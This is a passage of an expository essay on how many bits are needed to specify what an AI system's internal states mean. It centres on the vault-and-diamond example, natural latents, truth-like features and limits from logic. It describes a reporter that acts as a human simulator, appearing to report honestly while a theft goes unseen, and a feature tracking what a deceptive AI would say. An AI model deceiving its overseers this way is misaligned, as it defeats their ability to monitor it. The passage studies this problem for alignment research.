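Also in 2021, Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, examined whether adding a translator could shorten a program that models a human. People's answers to easy questions are mostly right, so a program that already contains the right answers can describe a human in fewer bits. Suppose the translator takes T bits, the human model takes H bits on its own, and having the right answers saves S of those H bits. A program with both parts then takes T + H − S bits, which is less than H if S is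 greater than T. But S can't be greater than H, so a translator longer than H bits always makes the program longer.

Christiano has also explained that "no obvious upper bound" refers to the translator's absolute length, not its length relative to the predictor. If the predictor counts as knowing something only when it uses that knowledge to predict better, the translator may need no more bits than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human's concepts. The translator might be as little as 0.1% of the predictor's length. Learning both together would then take hardly more information than learning the predictor alone.

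This would make the translator practical to train, but not necessarily to specify. A predictor with 60 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes about 10^12 bits, and 0.1% of that is a billion. Learning a billion more bits would add little to the training run, but supplying them through labels, at thirty seconds a bit, would take about 950 years without a break. Learning the predictor and translator together therefore only helps if something other than labels determines most of the translator.

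The simulator may also get longer. A reader of the 2021 report pointed out that the simulator has to imitate a person whom AI assistants have taught as much as the budget allows, and that a larger budget should make that person more complicated. Christiano agreed that the effect exists but was not sure it would continue indefinitely, because there may be a limit to the complexity of what people can work out by doing science. He also noted that if the assistants share their parameters with the predictor, they may not know much that the predictor doesn't.

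### Concepts that do not line up

Some of the system's concepts may be further from ours than others. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes to Yudkowsky the view that human concepts would have long translations in an advanced system's internal language, so instilling one would require very high precision. In the extreme case, the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

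Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the largest in concepts that depend partly on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. A system with no notion of effort might classify problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky puts human values in this last group of concepts. On his account, "the diamond is in the vault" should take relatively little information to specify, and "what people would want" should be among the concepts that take the most. He also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether training can reliably aim a system at a concept, even when a short translation exists.

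Sometimes the system draws finer distinctions than we do, and a human concept doesn't determine which of them it covers. Cristian Trout, who described training as a search for an interpretation, gives the example of jade. People used the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before chemists could tell them apart. Suppose a system has a separate concept for each mineral but none for jade, and every sample that people have labelled happens to be jadeite. The labels are then consistent with "jade" meaning only jadeite or meaning either mineral. Choosing between these meanings takes one bit, but someone who has never distinguished the minerals may have no opinion about which is right. The developer then has to decide, and further study of the network won't reveal the answer.

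The diamond maximiser would face the same choice with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A goal that refers only to carbon atoms leaves open whether carbon-14 counts. The answer matters little there, but whether a chimpanzee is a person is a similar question. People formed the concept of a person from whole human minds and have to decide how it applies to a mind with only some of the same abilities. If a system divides the unclear cases into n kinds, the developer may have up to n such decisions to make, at one bit each. These decisions require more information as the system's distinctions become finer, even if every translation is short.

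### Extending a concept from easy cases

Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles asked what would follow if someone had an automatic method for extending a concept beyond the cases that people can judge. They required that the method never wrongly answer yes, although it may wrongly answer no, and that it answer yes in at least one case outside the easy ones it learned from. In the vault, the easy cases might be plans that use only one piece of machinery.

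Such a method could run repeatedly. Each new "yes" is certain to be correct, so it can be added to the labelled cases. Training another predictor and reporter on the larger set then gives at least one more correct "yes". As long as there is always a predictor whose internal states allow the next step, the process stops only when no cases are left. A limited set of labels on simple plans would then determine the right answer for every plan, however strange.

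The three found this hard to believe, because people adjust their concepts when they meet something unfamiliar, and how they adjust them depends on what they want. For example, a paragliding event divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed until a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have classed this pilot in more than one sensible way, and they chose according to their purposes.

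A later exchange added the example of a dog that surgery turns into its own mirror image. All its organs are healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, is as good as the original. A method that extended "healthy" and "diamond" correctly would apparently have to know what people value about dogs and diamonds, and labels on plain factual questions do not seem to contain that knowledge. Flint, Shimi and Miles hoped to use this to prove that no such method is possible, but they did not find a proof.

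Some readers objected that constant progress need not lead to a complete answer. A program that classifies documents could learn to ignore one blank space at the end, then two, then three, and keep improving forever without learning to classify any document with different words. They also objected that errors accumulate. If the method mislabels one case in 1,024 and adds half a million cases, its chance of getting them all right is less than one in 10^222. Other readers thought the method could decline to answer when a concept becomes unclear. That would be enough for a planner that needs only one plan that definitely keeps the diamond safe. Flint doubted, however, that a system could recognise the unclear cases without knowing what people value.

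Another objection is that repeating a method can't add information to the labels and assumptions it started with. Suppose two readings fit all the easy labels but disagree about a new case. A method that must never give a false positive has to decline that case, since either reading could be the intended one. Running the method again doesn't help, because its answers follow from the same labels and assumptions. Flint accepted that repetition can't create information, but replied that nobody knows how many new cases the original labels already settle.

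The bit count supports the objection. Repetition can't reduce the remaining ambiguity, so if the method works beyond the easy cases, its assumptions must have supplied the missing bits. The main assumption is that some simple function of the predictor's states gives the correct answers, which is false if the translation is long.

### Agreement on many objectives

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits several parties must exchange to complete a task. Nayebi (2025) applied it to people and AI systems that need to agree in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. N agents, who may start from different prior beliefs, exchange messages until their estimates of each of M objectives differ by at most ε. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, requires them to reach this agreement with probability at least 1 − δ. Even perfectly rational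 agents with unlimited computing power must still communicate to reach agreement.

Nayebi proved that in some cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents and ε is the tolerance. For one person and one system with a single objective and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 27 bits, leaving aside a constant factor. A thousand objectives would require about 27,000 bits and a million about 27 million. Nayebi also proved an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of distinct situations the agents might have to consider. This bound is manageable for a task with 20 yes/no features, which allows about a million situations, but 300 features allow about 2 × 10^90.

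The lower bound comes from a construction built to make agreement as hard as possible. Ordinary concepts may have so much in common that agreeing on a few of them settles many others, in which case the bound would greatly overstate the information needed. The bound rises with the number of objectives, but its formula has no term for how different the agents' concepts are, so it doesn't show that agreement takes more information when those concepts are further apart.

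Agreement is also a weaker requirement than a correct reading. A human simulator agrees with the human on every question, so it would satisfy Nayebi's condition even while the diamond was being stolen. The bits exchanged in reaching agreement could therefore give a developer no information about what the system represents. The bound also applies to the total number of bits, not to the number the developer has to supply, and a system might already have learned most of them from human writing during pretraining.

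## The view that a few bits are enough

A passenger can direct a taxi driver to the main station in a few words because the driver already knows the city. Similarly, if a capable system has already formed the concept "the diamond is in the vault", a developer might be able to specify it with little information, without writing out a translation.

### Pointing at something in another model

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes what is involved in pointing an AI system to what a person wants. In his example, the system shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One of these worlds contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures do show it, probably as news photographs, the system may learn only that people dislike seeing genocide in the news.

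The person cares about what happens, including things no picture will ever show. Most of these things are latent variables, which a model of the world uses to explain observations but which are not observed directly. For example, a person observes the light reaching their eyes and infers latent variables such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Wentworth argues that human values are a function of the actual state of such variables, not of anyone's estimates of them. A system that tries to help by using the person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but the system's own better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what makes them correspond.

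Some concepts correspond to nothing in the world. A person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, for example, but there are no ghosts. The concept of a tree does correspond to something, because the same pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree helps to predict the next. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different model of the world would recognise that pattern. The hope that a few bits are enough is largely a hope that the concepts we need also correspond to patterns of this kind.

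In Abram Demski's version of the idea, the compressed pointer, a system's goal refers to human values without listing them. The goal could therefore be far simpler than the values, and the system could aim to cooperate with people while knowing very little about them. If five entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were enough to express "do what these people would want", naming them would take 125 bits, plus a few more to specify how they combine.

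A pointer this short can still get one crucial bit wrong. Suppose someone buys ice cream every day. They might like ice cream and act sensibly, or they might hate it and always do the opposite of what would satisfy their wishes. Both explanations predict the same purchases, and the second is barely longer than the first. Stuart Armstrong showed that, in general, behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's values, and preferring simple explanations doesn't fix this. The developer has to add assumptions about how people's actions relate to what they want. Demski notes that people often judge each other's wants correctly, so they must already have assumptions that work, and developers might be able to give these to a system.

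The system may also have no internal concept that matches the human one. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single hidden condition behind them. A system could model each of these problems in detail and have no variable for depression. Demski doubts that the system should adopt the closest translation, since there may be no good one. The alternative is to let it use its own model, provided people have reason to believe that its estimates track what they care about. A patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist over their own judgement in this way. But people then need a way to tell when that trust is justified, and in the vault example, the thief has tampered with the evidence they would use.

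### What word learning implies

Children can learn a new word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer from this that a child must work out the possible meanings almost entirely before hearing the word.

Suppose that a toddler's view at one moment contains a million bits, and that any rule for sorting such views into "yes" and "no" could be the meaning of "cow". There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules, by the same count that gave 2^(2^20) for 20 yes/no values, so picking one takes 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with 301,030 digits. Even if each example supplied a million bits, the number of examples needed would have 301,024 digits, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet a toddler who has heard an adult call one cow "cow" can often point to another, so the meanings the toddler considers must be a tiny fraction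 of the possible rules.

On this account, children first sort what they see into groups and then attach words to the groups. If a child has 1,000 groups that don't overlap, one example of "cow" supplies the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the right one. David Lorell tried a small version of the first step by running a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises. Specifying a flower's group in one run took 1.57 bits on average, but only about 0.22 if its group in the other run was already known. Two learners could therefore form nearly the same groups separately and need only about one example of each to agree on names.

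The iris task is easy, however, because both runs used the same program and the same four measurements, whereas a child has to work out what to measure. Everyday categories also overlap, so an example of a cow is also an example of an animal and perhaps of something brown.

Fast learning also doesn't imply that there are few possible meanings. Children would learn just as fast with an extremely large number of possible meanings if they and adults ranked them in nearly the same order. Suppose Alice has to find Bob, who could be anywhere in the galaxy and can send her only a short message. He sends "the moon". Both come from Earth, so Alice knows which moon he probably means and that it has only one habitable base. With a longer message, Bob could have directed her to any other point in the galaxy. Someone who watched a few rounds of this game might wrongly conclude that there were only a few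 places to hide. The word-learning argument therefore shows only that the child assigns a substantial prior probability to few meanings.

If children consider few meanings because the world itself falls into a small number of useful groups, a network that learns about the same world should find those groups too. But the network may rank the possible meanings quite differently from people if children and adults agree because they have similar brains.

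Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression Without a Common Prior*, explain how badly communication can fail when two people rank possible thoughts differently. If they had the same prior, they could number every possible thought from most to least likely and communicate a thought by its number, which would keep their messages about as short as possible on average. But if their priors differ even slightly, every message may be wrong. For example, if the listener's list has one extra thought in third place, "25" picks out the thought that the speaker ranks 24th. Juba and colleagues then studied codes that still work when the two priors differ by a limited amount, and found that these look much more like ordinary language than existing digital codes do. To specify a system's concepts in a few bits, a developer therefore needs some assurance about how far the system's prior is from ours.

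Steven Byrnes agrees that children form concepts first and attach words later, but he doubts that anyone can characterise those concepts except as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. He gives the example of a person who was attacked by a squirrel ten years ago. The possibility of another attack may be prominent in all of that person's decisions and in nobody else's. If many human concepts depend on the learner in this way, studying the world will not reveal them.

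### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell propose a mathematical test for concepts that do not depend on the learner in this way. They call a variable that passes the test a natural latent. The test uses two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, and a latent variable, Λ.

Suppose one bent coin lands heads 80% of the time and another 20%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it ten times in the morning and ten more in the afternoon. X1 is the morning's results, X2 is the afternoon's results, and Λ is which coin they picked.

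The first condition is mediation. For anyone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

The coin meets this condition exactly, because the morning's tosses help to predict the afternoon's only by indicating which coin it is.

The second condition is redundancy, which requires each part to determine Λ on its own:

H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0

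Here H(Λ | X1) is the average number of bits about Λ that are missing after someone has seen X1. In practice, the test allows a small error ε instead of requiring zero. Specifying the coin takes one bit, and after ten tosses about 0.065 bits are missing, so the coin is approximately a natural latent.

The number of heads in the morning meets only the first condition, because you can't work it out from the afternoon's tosses. The fact that the object is a coin meets only the second, because it doesn't explain why a morning with many heads tends to be followed by an afternoon with many heads. A more familiar natural latent is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a container. You can measure the temperature from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of another some distance away.

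Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about two learners, Alice and Bob, who divide their observations into the same two parts, X1 and X2, and make the same predictions about them. The theorem assumes that each learner's latent variables satisfy mediation, which means they account for all of the dependence between X1 and X2. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

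The "if" half holds because Alice can recover a natural latent from either part alone, so the two parts share that information. Bob's variables account for everything the parts share, so they must contain the latent. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses the raw observations X1 as his latent variable. This trivially satisfies mediation, and so does using X2. Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each part must determine it.

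The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most were heads, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The batches are related only through the coin's bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about the first majority, or about 0.12 bits.

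The theorem does answer the claim that two learners' concepts could be completely unrelated even though their predictions match, but it gives a developer less than it seems to. For many pairs of observations, no interesting natural latent exists. When one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit its length. Bob's latent variable could be the raw data, and Alice's concept would then be a function of Bob's only in the sense that it is a function of the data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the long translator that Christiano and colleagues worry about. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would also still have to find out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

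The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy but requires the learners' predictions about the two parts to match exactly. This requirement also fits the vault poorly, because a developer wants a predictor that predicts better than people do.

Small errors are a problem too. Suppose two cameras film a stand in the vault. The diamond is on it about half the time, and in one case in a thousand a thief has left a fake that looks perfect on both cameras. If X1 and X2 are whether each camera shows a diamond on the stand, "the diamond is in the vault" passes both tests with an error of about 0.01 bits, while "the picture shows a diamond" passes both with no error. By this measure, the two concepts are almost the same, and the unwanted one is slightly more natural. A developer could choose other observations that would distinguish a fake from a diamond, such as weight and hardness,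 but would have to know in advance what sort of evidence would reveal a fake.

### A short list of things like truth

Collin Burns made a different case for a small candidate set, based on how a model represents truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had searched a model's activations, without labels, for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns then considered how many such features a future model with superhuman knowledge would contain.

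Burns expects a language model to have only a few truth-like features. Representing whether a statement is true, and whether a person would think it is true, helps the model predict what comes next. Computing whether Bill Gates would think it is true helps little unless the text is about him. If so, researchers could find one truth-like feature, then look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had them all. Burns guesses that choosing the model's own beliefs from the resulting list would take between one and three bits. Even 10 bits, enough to choose from 1,024 features, would still be little information.

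Burns also thinks that those last bits may not require labels. Suppose only two features are left, one for what people would say and one for what the model believes. On questions that only the model can answer, the first should give probabilities near 50%, and the second should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. There might also be a third feature for what a deceptive AI would say, and its probabilities would be near 0% or 100% too. Burns tentatively suggests that a liar has to keep track of its lies. If so, disagreements between the second and third features should be easier to predict from the representations behind the third.

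The first test works on questions where people know they don't know the answer. In the vault, a good fake makes people confident and wrong, so the feature for human opinion indicates as much confidence as the feature for the model's belief. Researchers would have to identify the right feature using other questions, such as unsolved problems in mathematics, and then rely on it in the vault.

Burns also raised a more basic worry, that the model's belief may not be on the list. A system could have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, as a game-playing system can have concepts about the board that it has never linked to words. Burns replied that the right prompt could create the connection. If a prompt contains several very hard questions with correct answers, a good enough predictor should expect the next answer to be correct as well, and to predict it the model has to represent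 which answers are true. One critic answered that this doesn't establish how simple that representation is. If "report the truth" is a simpler function of the activations than "give whatever answer scores best in training", then ordinary training with labels should find it too, and if it isn't, Burns's method may also fail. The critic still thought truth was more likely than not to be the simpler function, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. Burns gave a 75 to 80% chance that models will represent truth this way or that developers can easily make them do so.

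### Total bits and added bits

Any argument that a few bits are enough relies on training to have supplied the rest. In a discussion of Nayebi's lower bound on the bits needed for agreement, one participant suggested that human values could be very large, complex and fragile, yet almost entirely deducible from the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The developer would then need to supply only a pointer to those values.

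A defender of the bound replied that a pointer is an index into a huge set of possibilities, and that building the index already means resolving the same ambiguity. On this view, pretraining only changes when the information is supplied. The first participant agreed but argued that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Thirty trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store. Nayebi's formula gives 27 million bits for a million objectives. Labelling at thirty seconds a bit would take about 26 years to supply them, but they amount to less than a ten-millionth of the bits in the pretraining text.

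The defender is right about the total number of bits, and the first participant is right about the number a developer has to add. But human writing contains a great deal of information both about diamonds and vaults and about what people believe when they look at a screen, so it can help a network build either a direct translator or a human simulator.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures added bits. The hypothesis is roughly that a pretrained model already has most of what it needs for many tasks, so later training has little to add. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and estimates how short that program can be when it has access to a particular model. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, machine translation and following instructions.

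Programs of a few kilobytes were sometimes enough to adapt pretrained models to perform strongly on these tasks, but the models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced this to less than a kilobyte. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which would take 67 hours to supply as labels at thirty seconds a bit. A gigabyte would take roughly 7,600 years. Part of the reduction again comes from information supplied earlier, because developers choose the data and rewards for post-training.

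Some of that information may not have to come from human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a chat assistant without human supervision, starting from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 model. It outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. Their method also did about as well as training on human labels at checking solutions to maths problems and recognising common misconceptions.

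In all these experiments, researchers could score the answers. A program of a few thousand bits that gets a model to translate well specifies a behaviour, whichever internal states produce it. In the vault example, the internal states matter because the developer has to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

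## Do theorems on definability and computability limit a finite network?

Logicians have proved that some concepts cannot be defined in a given language, and that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. Most of these theorems concern infinite collections, such as all the whole numbers or all possible programs. A trained network has finitely many parts, takes inputs of limited size and finishes its calculation after a set number of steps. If the theorems also applied to networks, they might show that no amount of information could specify what some internal states mean. Whether they matter to a developer depends on how much of each theorem holds for a finite system.

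### When a theory fixes a concept

In logic, a theory is a list of sentences that someone accepts as true. In 1900 Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a theory does not fix one concept in terms of others. The method is to find two situations in which the whole theory is true and the other concepts apply to the same things, but that one concept applies to different things.

*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives a small example. Its theory states that "taller than" puts people in a single order, that someone is tallest, and that nobody is taller than the tallest person. "Tallest" can then be defined as the person whom nobody is taller than, but "taller than" can't be defined using only "tallest". For example, the order from the top could be Ann, Bea, Cal in one situation and Ann, Cal, Bea in another. The theory is true and Ann is tallest in both, so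 a definition using only "tallest" would have to give the same "taller than" pairs in both, but the pairs differ.

Evert Beth proved in 1953 that this method never misses. Let T be a first-order theory, R one of its words, and S some of its other words. T implicitly defines R if any two interpretations that make T true, have the same domain and agree on the words in S also agree on R. T explicitly defines R if it implies a sentence of the form "R applies to x exactly when...", completed by a formula that uses only words in S. Beth's theorem is that T implicitly defines R if and only if T explicitly defines R. (Beth proved it for the case where S contains all the other words, and the general version followed from later work.)

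The definition can be hard to spot. Suppose you know which airports a trip of exactly three flights connects, and which ones a trip of exactly four connects. Ten Cate and Comer point out that this determines which ones a trip of five flights connects. One definition is that five flights lead from x to y exactly when there is an airport u such that four flights lead from x to u, and every airport with a three-flight trip to u also has a four-flight trip to y. If there is a five-flight trip from x to y, let u be the last stop before y. Any three-flight trip to u can then be extended to y with one more flight. Conversely, if such a u exists, take the first stop on a four-flight trip from x to u. That stop has a three-flight trip to u, so it also has a four-flight trip to y, and adding the flight from x makes five.

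To apply the theorem to readings, let S be the network's states, R the human concept, and T the developer's labels and assumptions. The developer has the actual network, so its states are fixed and Putnam's shuffles do not affect them. Unless the labels and assumptions imply a definition of the concept in terms of those states, they leave at least two readings of it.

Padoa's method works for finite systems. In the vault example, let D be the state for the diamond being in the vault and P the state for the picture showing one. If D and P agree in every labelled clip, the labels fit both states and so do not determine the concept. The labels also fit "D and P" and "D or P", so choosing among the four rules takes two more bits. If we assume that the concept is a single state, only D and P remain, and one bit is enough to choose between them.

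Sometimes a theory falls just short of defining a concept. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2025) gives the example of a theory whose only content is that a concept applies either exactly where some other concept does or exactly where it doesn't. The theory is one bit short of a definition, as is a developer who has found a direction that separates true statements from false ones but doesn't know which end means true. Lars Svenonius proved a general result about such cases. Suppose that, in every interpretation of the theory, any reshuffling of the objects that preserves the old concepts also preserves the new one. Then the theory implies that one of a finite list of definitions is correct. Choosing from a list of k definitions takes at most log2 k bits.

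### Definitions that exist but are too long

Beth's theorem guarantees that a definition exists but doesn't limit its length. Harvey Friedman proved in 1976 that no computable function of the theory's length limits it either. For any rule a computer can follow to turn a theory's length into a larger number, such as ten to the power of that length, some theory fixes a concept whose shortest definition is longer than the number the rule gives. Ten Cate and Comer state the result for interpolants, the formulas from which the standard proof of Beth's theorem gets its definitions. Grünstäudl (2024), in *The Beth-Definability Theorem and the Complexity of Explicit Definitions*, gives the version for definitions, measured by their use of "every" and "some".

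This is weaker support than it seems for the view that a correct translation may exist but have no useful limit on its length, because a long definition does not have to contain many bits. A program that lists the consequences of the theory one by one will eventually reach the definition, so the theory and a short search program are enough to specify it. The developer instead needs computing time to run the search, and no computable function limits that either.

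Friedman's theorem also relies on theories about collections of unlimited size. If the relevant part of one network's state consists of b yes/no values, a table with 2^b lines can define any concept that depends only on them. This puts an upper limit on the length of a definition, but the limit has no practical use for 300 values because the table would be far too long to write out.

The length of a definition also depends on which concepts are already available. Friedman (2005), in *Complexity of notions/intermediate degrees*, proposed measuring a notion's complexity by the number of symbols needed to define it in a chosen language, where later definitions can build on earlier ones. For example, someone can define "a trip of 1,048,576 flights" with 20 short definitions, starting with a two-flight trip, then defining a four-flight trip as two of those, and so on. A definition that described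 the route one flight at a time would mention more than a million stops. A translation from a network's states could be short for the same reason, if the network has already computed the intermediate concepts.

One result on length does hold even when only finite structures are considered. It concerns formulas limited to n variables, which restricts how many objects they can refer to at once. According to *Finite-variable logics do not have weak Beth definability property* (2014), for any n of at least three, some concepts can be defined implicitly with n variables, but any explicit definition of them needs more. By analogy, someone who can attend to only a few parts of a network at once might have evidence that fixes a concept and still be unable to write the concept down.

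Van Benthem makes a similar point about supervenience. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if the first can't differ unless the second do, as mental facts may supervene on physical ones. For a first-order theory, Beth's theorem turns supervenience into an explicit definition, which seems to reduce the mental to the physical. But van Benthem suggests that if the definition is too unwieldy for people to grasp, the reduction may make little difference to them. An unwieldy definition is a more serious problem for a developer, because monitoring a network requires a definition that a person, or at least a program, can use.

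### Truth and the language of arithmetic

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic. That language has words for whole numbers, addition, multiplication and logic. Each of its sentences can be given a code number, but no formula in the language applies to exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If one did, a method Gödel invented would produce a sentence equivalent to "the sentence with code number n is not true", where n is its own code number. That sentence would be true if and only if it was not true, which is impossible.

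For any limit on how many times a sentence can alternate between "every" and "some", a formula can still define truth for all the sentences within that limit. Each higher limit needs a new formula, so no single formula covers them all.

A developer who wanted a reporter to answer every question, including questions about its own answers, would run into a version of this problem. If someone asked the reporter, "Will you answer no to this question?", neither yes nor no would be correct, even for a finite reporter. But the reporter can decline this question and still answer correctly about the vault. "The diamond is in the vault" contains neither "every" nor "some", so even the most limited partial definition of truth would cover it.

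A program can determine whether any given first-order sentence about a finite network's parts is true by checking the parts. But a sentence with five nested uses of "every" or "some" can require 10^30 checks in a network with a million parts.

### Bits that axioms do not supply

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in the slightly stronger form J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, applies to every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. For any such theory, there is a sentence about whole numbers that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

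An undecided sentence is either true or false, so the theory is missing one bit of information. Someone who knew the answer could add it as an axiom, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged theory, so even a million such additions would leave other sentences undecided. Even the complete list of arithmetical truths, which no computer can produce, has unintended interpretations.

Gregory Chaitin made this quantitative. The halting probability, Ω, is the chance that a program eventually stops if its bits are chosen by coin toss until the program is complete. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits stop. Chaitin proved that a theory whose axioms contain n bits, and which proves nothing false about Ω, can determine at most n + c digits of Ω. The constant c depends on the choice of computer and formal language but not on the axioms.

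Ω has infinitely many digits, but a similar result for finite concepts follows from counting. A rule that sorts the combinations of 20 yes/no values into two groups can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits, one for each combination. In any one language, fewer than one in a thousand of these rules have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full table, because there are too few short descriptions. This result applies to networks, but people learn "diamond" easily, which suggests that it is not a typical rule.

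No program can calculate, for every concept, the length of its shortest description. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string of bits whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it would be a description of that string, which is a contradiction. In a related result, Chaitin proved that, for a given formal language, a theory with n bits of axioms cannot prove that any particular string needs a description longer than n + c bits, for some constant c.

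These results make one side of the dispute about long translations easier to prove than the other. A developer can show that a short translation exists by finding one, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. A limit on running time would make the search finite, since the developer could try every program below a certain length. But there are about 10^30 programs shorter than 100 bits, so trying them all is impossible in practice for most concepts of interest.

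### Testing every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it stops. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Giving the same answers as a direct translator is such a property. If an algorithm could test for it, you could find out whether any other program stops by building a reporter that first runs that program and then answers as a direct translator would. The reporter would pass the test if and only if the program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

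A reporter made from an ordinary neural network always stops, so this proof does not apply. In principle, someone could test the reporter on every input, although testing every black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels would take about 10^301 runs. The tester would also need to know the correct answer for each input, which nobody does in the vault example, and Rice's theorem does not make that problem any harder.

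The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving that one particular program is safe, or from designing programs that are easy to check. It applies to a program's outputs rather than its internal states, and two programs can give identical answers while representing different things along the way. Some questions about what happens inside a program are also undecidable, such as whether it ever reaches a certain line. But an ordinary network passes every input through the same fixed series of layers, so it always reaches each one.

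### Computable addition

Tennenbaum's theorem shows that computability can exclude unintended interpretations of Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for whole numbers. If a countable interpretation of these axioms has a different structure from the ordinary whole numbers, no program can compute its addition, however you number its objects. Requiring addition to be computable therefore leaves only the intended structure, which no list of first-order sentences can do.

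Critics consider this argument circular, as Maia (2019) explains in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*. An addition operation is computable if a program always gets the answer in a finite number of steps, and "finite" means that a whole number counts the steps. So we can't use "computable" to settle what "whole number" means. Putnam similarly objected that talk about ideal machines is part of mathematics and so needs interpreting too.

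Maia also objects that, in a logic that tolerates some contradictions, Peano arithmetic has finite interpretations whose addition is computable. In one kind, all the numbers beyond a certain point collapse into a single number that both is and isn't its own successor. Requiring computable addition doesn't exclude these interpretations, so anyone who relies on the argument must also defend ordinary logic or add another requirement.

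A developer could try to avoid the circularity by running an adding machine instead of describing one. Lewis drew a similar distinction between imposing a constraint and stating it. But any actual machine handles only numbers up to some size, so its whole history fits both addition and a rule that matches addition up to that size and gives 5 for anything larger. This is the sceptical problem that Kripke found in Wittgenstein.

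In ordinary logic, Peano arithmetic has no finite interpretations, so the theorem does not apply directly to finite networks. Requiring only that a reading of a network be computable would exclude nothing, since every mapping from a finite set of states to yes or no is computable. To exclude unwanted readings, a developer would have to limit how long a reading is or how much computation it takes.

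### Describing one finite structure

A single first-order sentence can describe any finite structure up to isomorphism, meaning that everything the sentence fits has the same structure. It states how many objects there are and, for each pair, whether the relation holds. For 4,096 objects and one relation, that is 16,777,216 yes/no facts. It leaves only symmetry unresolved. For the ring of four objects, it still allows eight ways to assign the names.

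Symmetry is a minor problem within one trained network, because the file that stores the network gives every neuron a layer and a number, so "neuron 17 in layer 5" identifies exactly one. Once the formal language includes this numbering, every set of parts has a definition, though perhaps a very long one. A developer who doesn't know whether "the diamond is in the vault" means D or P can already define both, but lacks the one bit that specifies which of them the concept matches.

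Beth's theorem fails if we consider only finite structures. One example from ten Cate and Comer uses branching trees, which have the same shape as a knockout tournament where two matches feed into each later one. We can express the concept "the path back from the final to the first round has an even number of steps" by numbering each pair of feeder matches 1 and 2. From the final, we go back to a match numbered 2, then to one numbered 1, and keep alternating until we reach the first round. The path ends on a 1 exactly when the number of steps is even. The result doesn't depend on which match gets which number, so the shape of the tournament fixes the concept. Yet no single first-order formula about the shape alone expresses it for tournaments of every size.

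If no tournament has more than 20 rounds, though, a formula can list the even cases. The failure matters only when one definition has to work for structures of every size, such as a single rule for reading a concept in networks of any depth.

An irregular structure can be described without deeply nested logic. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of n points is linked. For large n, a sentence that nests "every" and "some" about log2 n levels deep is almost always enough to specify the whole pattern of links. For a million points, that is about 20 levels. The sentence still has to be very long, because a million points form about 500 billion pairs and each pair adds one bit of information.

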